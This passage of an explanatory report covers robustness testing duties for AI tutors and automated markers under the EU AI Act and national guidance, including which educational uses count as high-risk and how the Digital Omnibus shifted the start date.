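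In other, more relevant parts of *Generative AI*, the Department expects companies to test with a diverse and realistic range of users, to test new versions before release, and to make products that consistently perform as intended. Real users misspell words, so a test without misspellings would hardly meet the first expectation. The Department also wants products to ask learners for input before giving answers, and to show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. The student answers that ChatGPT invented in 2023 would clearly fail this standard. However, the Department sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests.

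The European Union's AI Act requires robustness only from systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must perform consistently throughout their lifetime and be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise from interaction with people. A student's spelling mistake seems to fit that description, although the article doesn't mention spelling. Under Article 13, a system's instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which the provider tested it. A school could check these instructions for evidence of how an automated marker handles typos before buying it.

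Many tutors will fall outside this duty. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples of what counts as high-risk:

| Use in education | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Marking tests or assignments that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| A learning assistant whose reports help the teacher decide grades | Yes |
| Deciding which course level a student should join | Yes |
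| A language app that students choose to use, with no formal credential | No |
| A pronunciation tool whose feedback goes only to the student | No |

The biology tutor is probably not high-risk if students use it only for practice. It probably is if it sends the teacher a report that affects students' grades. In May, the Commission published further guidance on these boundaries, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

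The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start for educational systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, those intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

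It is also unclear how much testing will satisfy the duty. Article 15 contains no figures and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in the robustness provisions. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist suggests that companies keep reports of tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". For an automated marker, those conditions should include the spelling of the students whose work it will mark.
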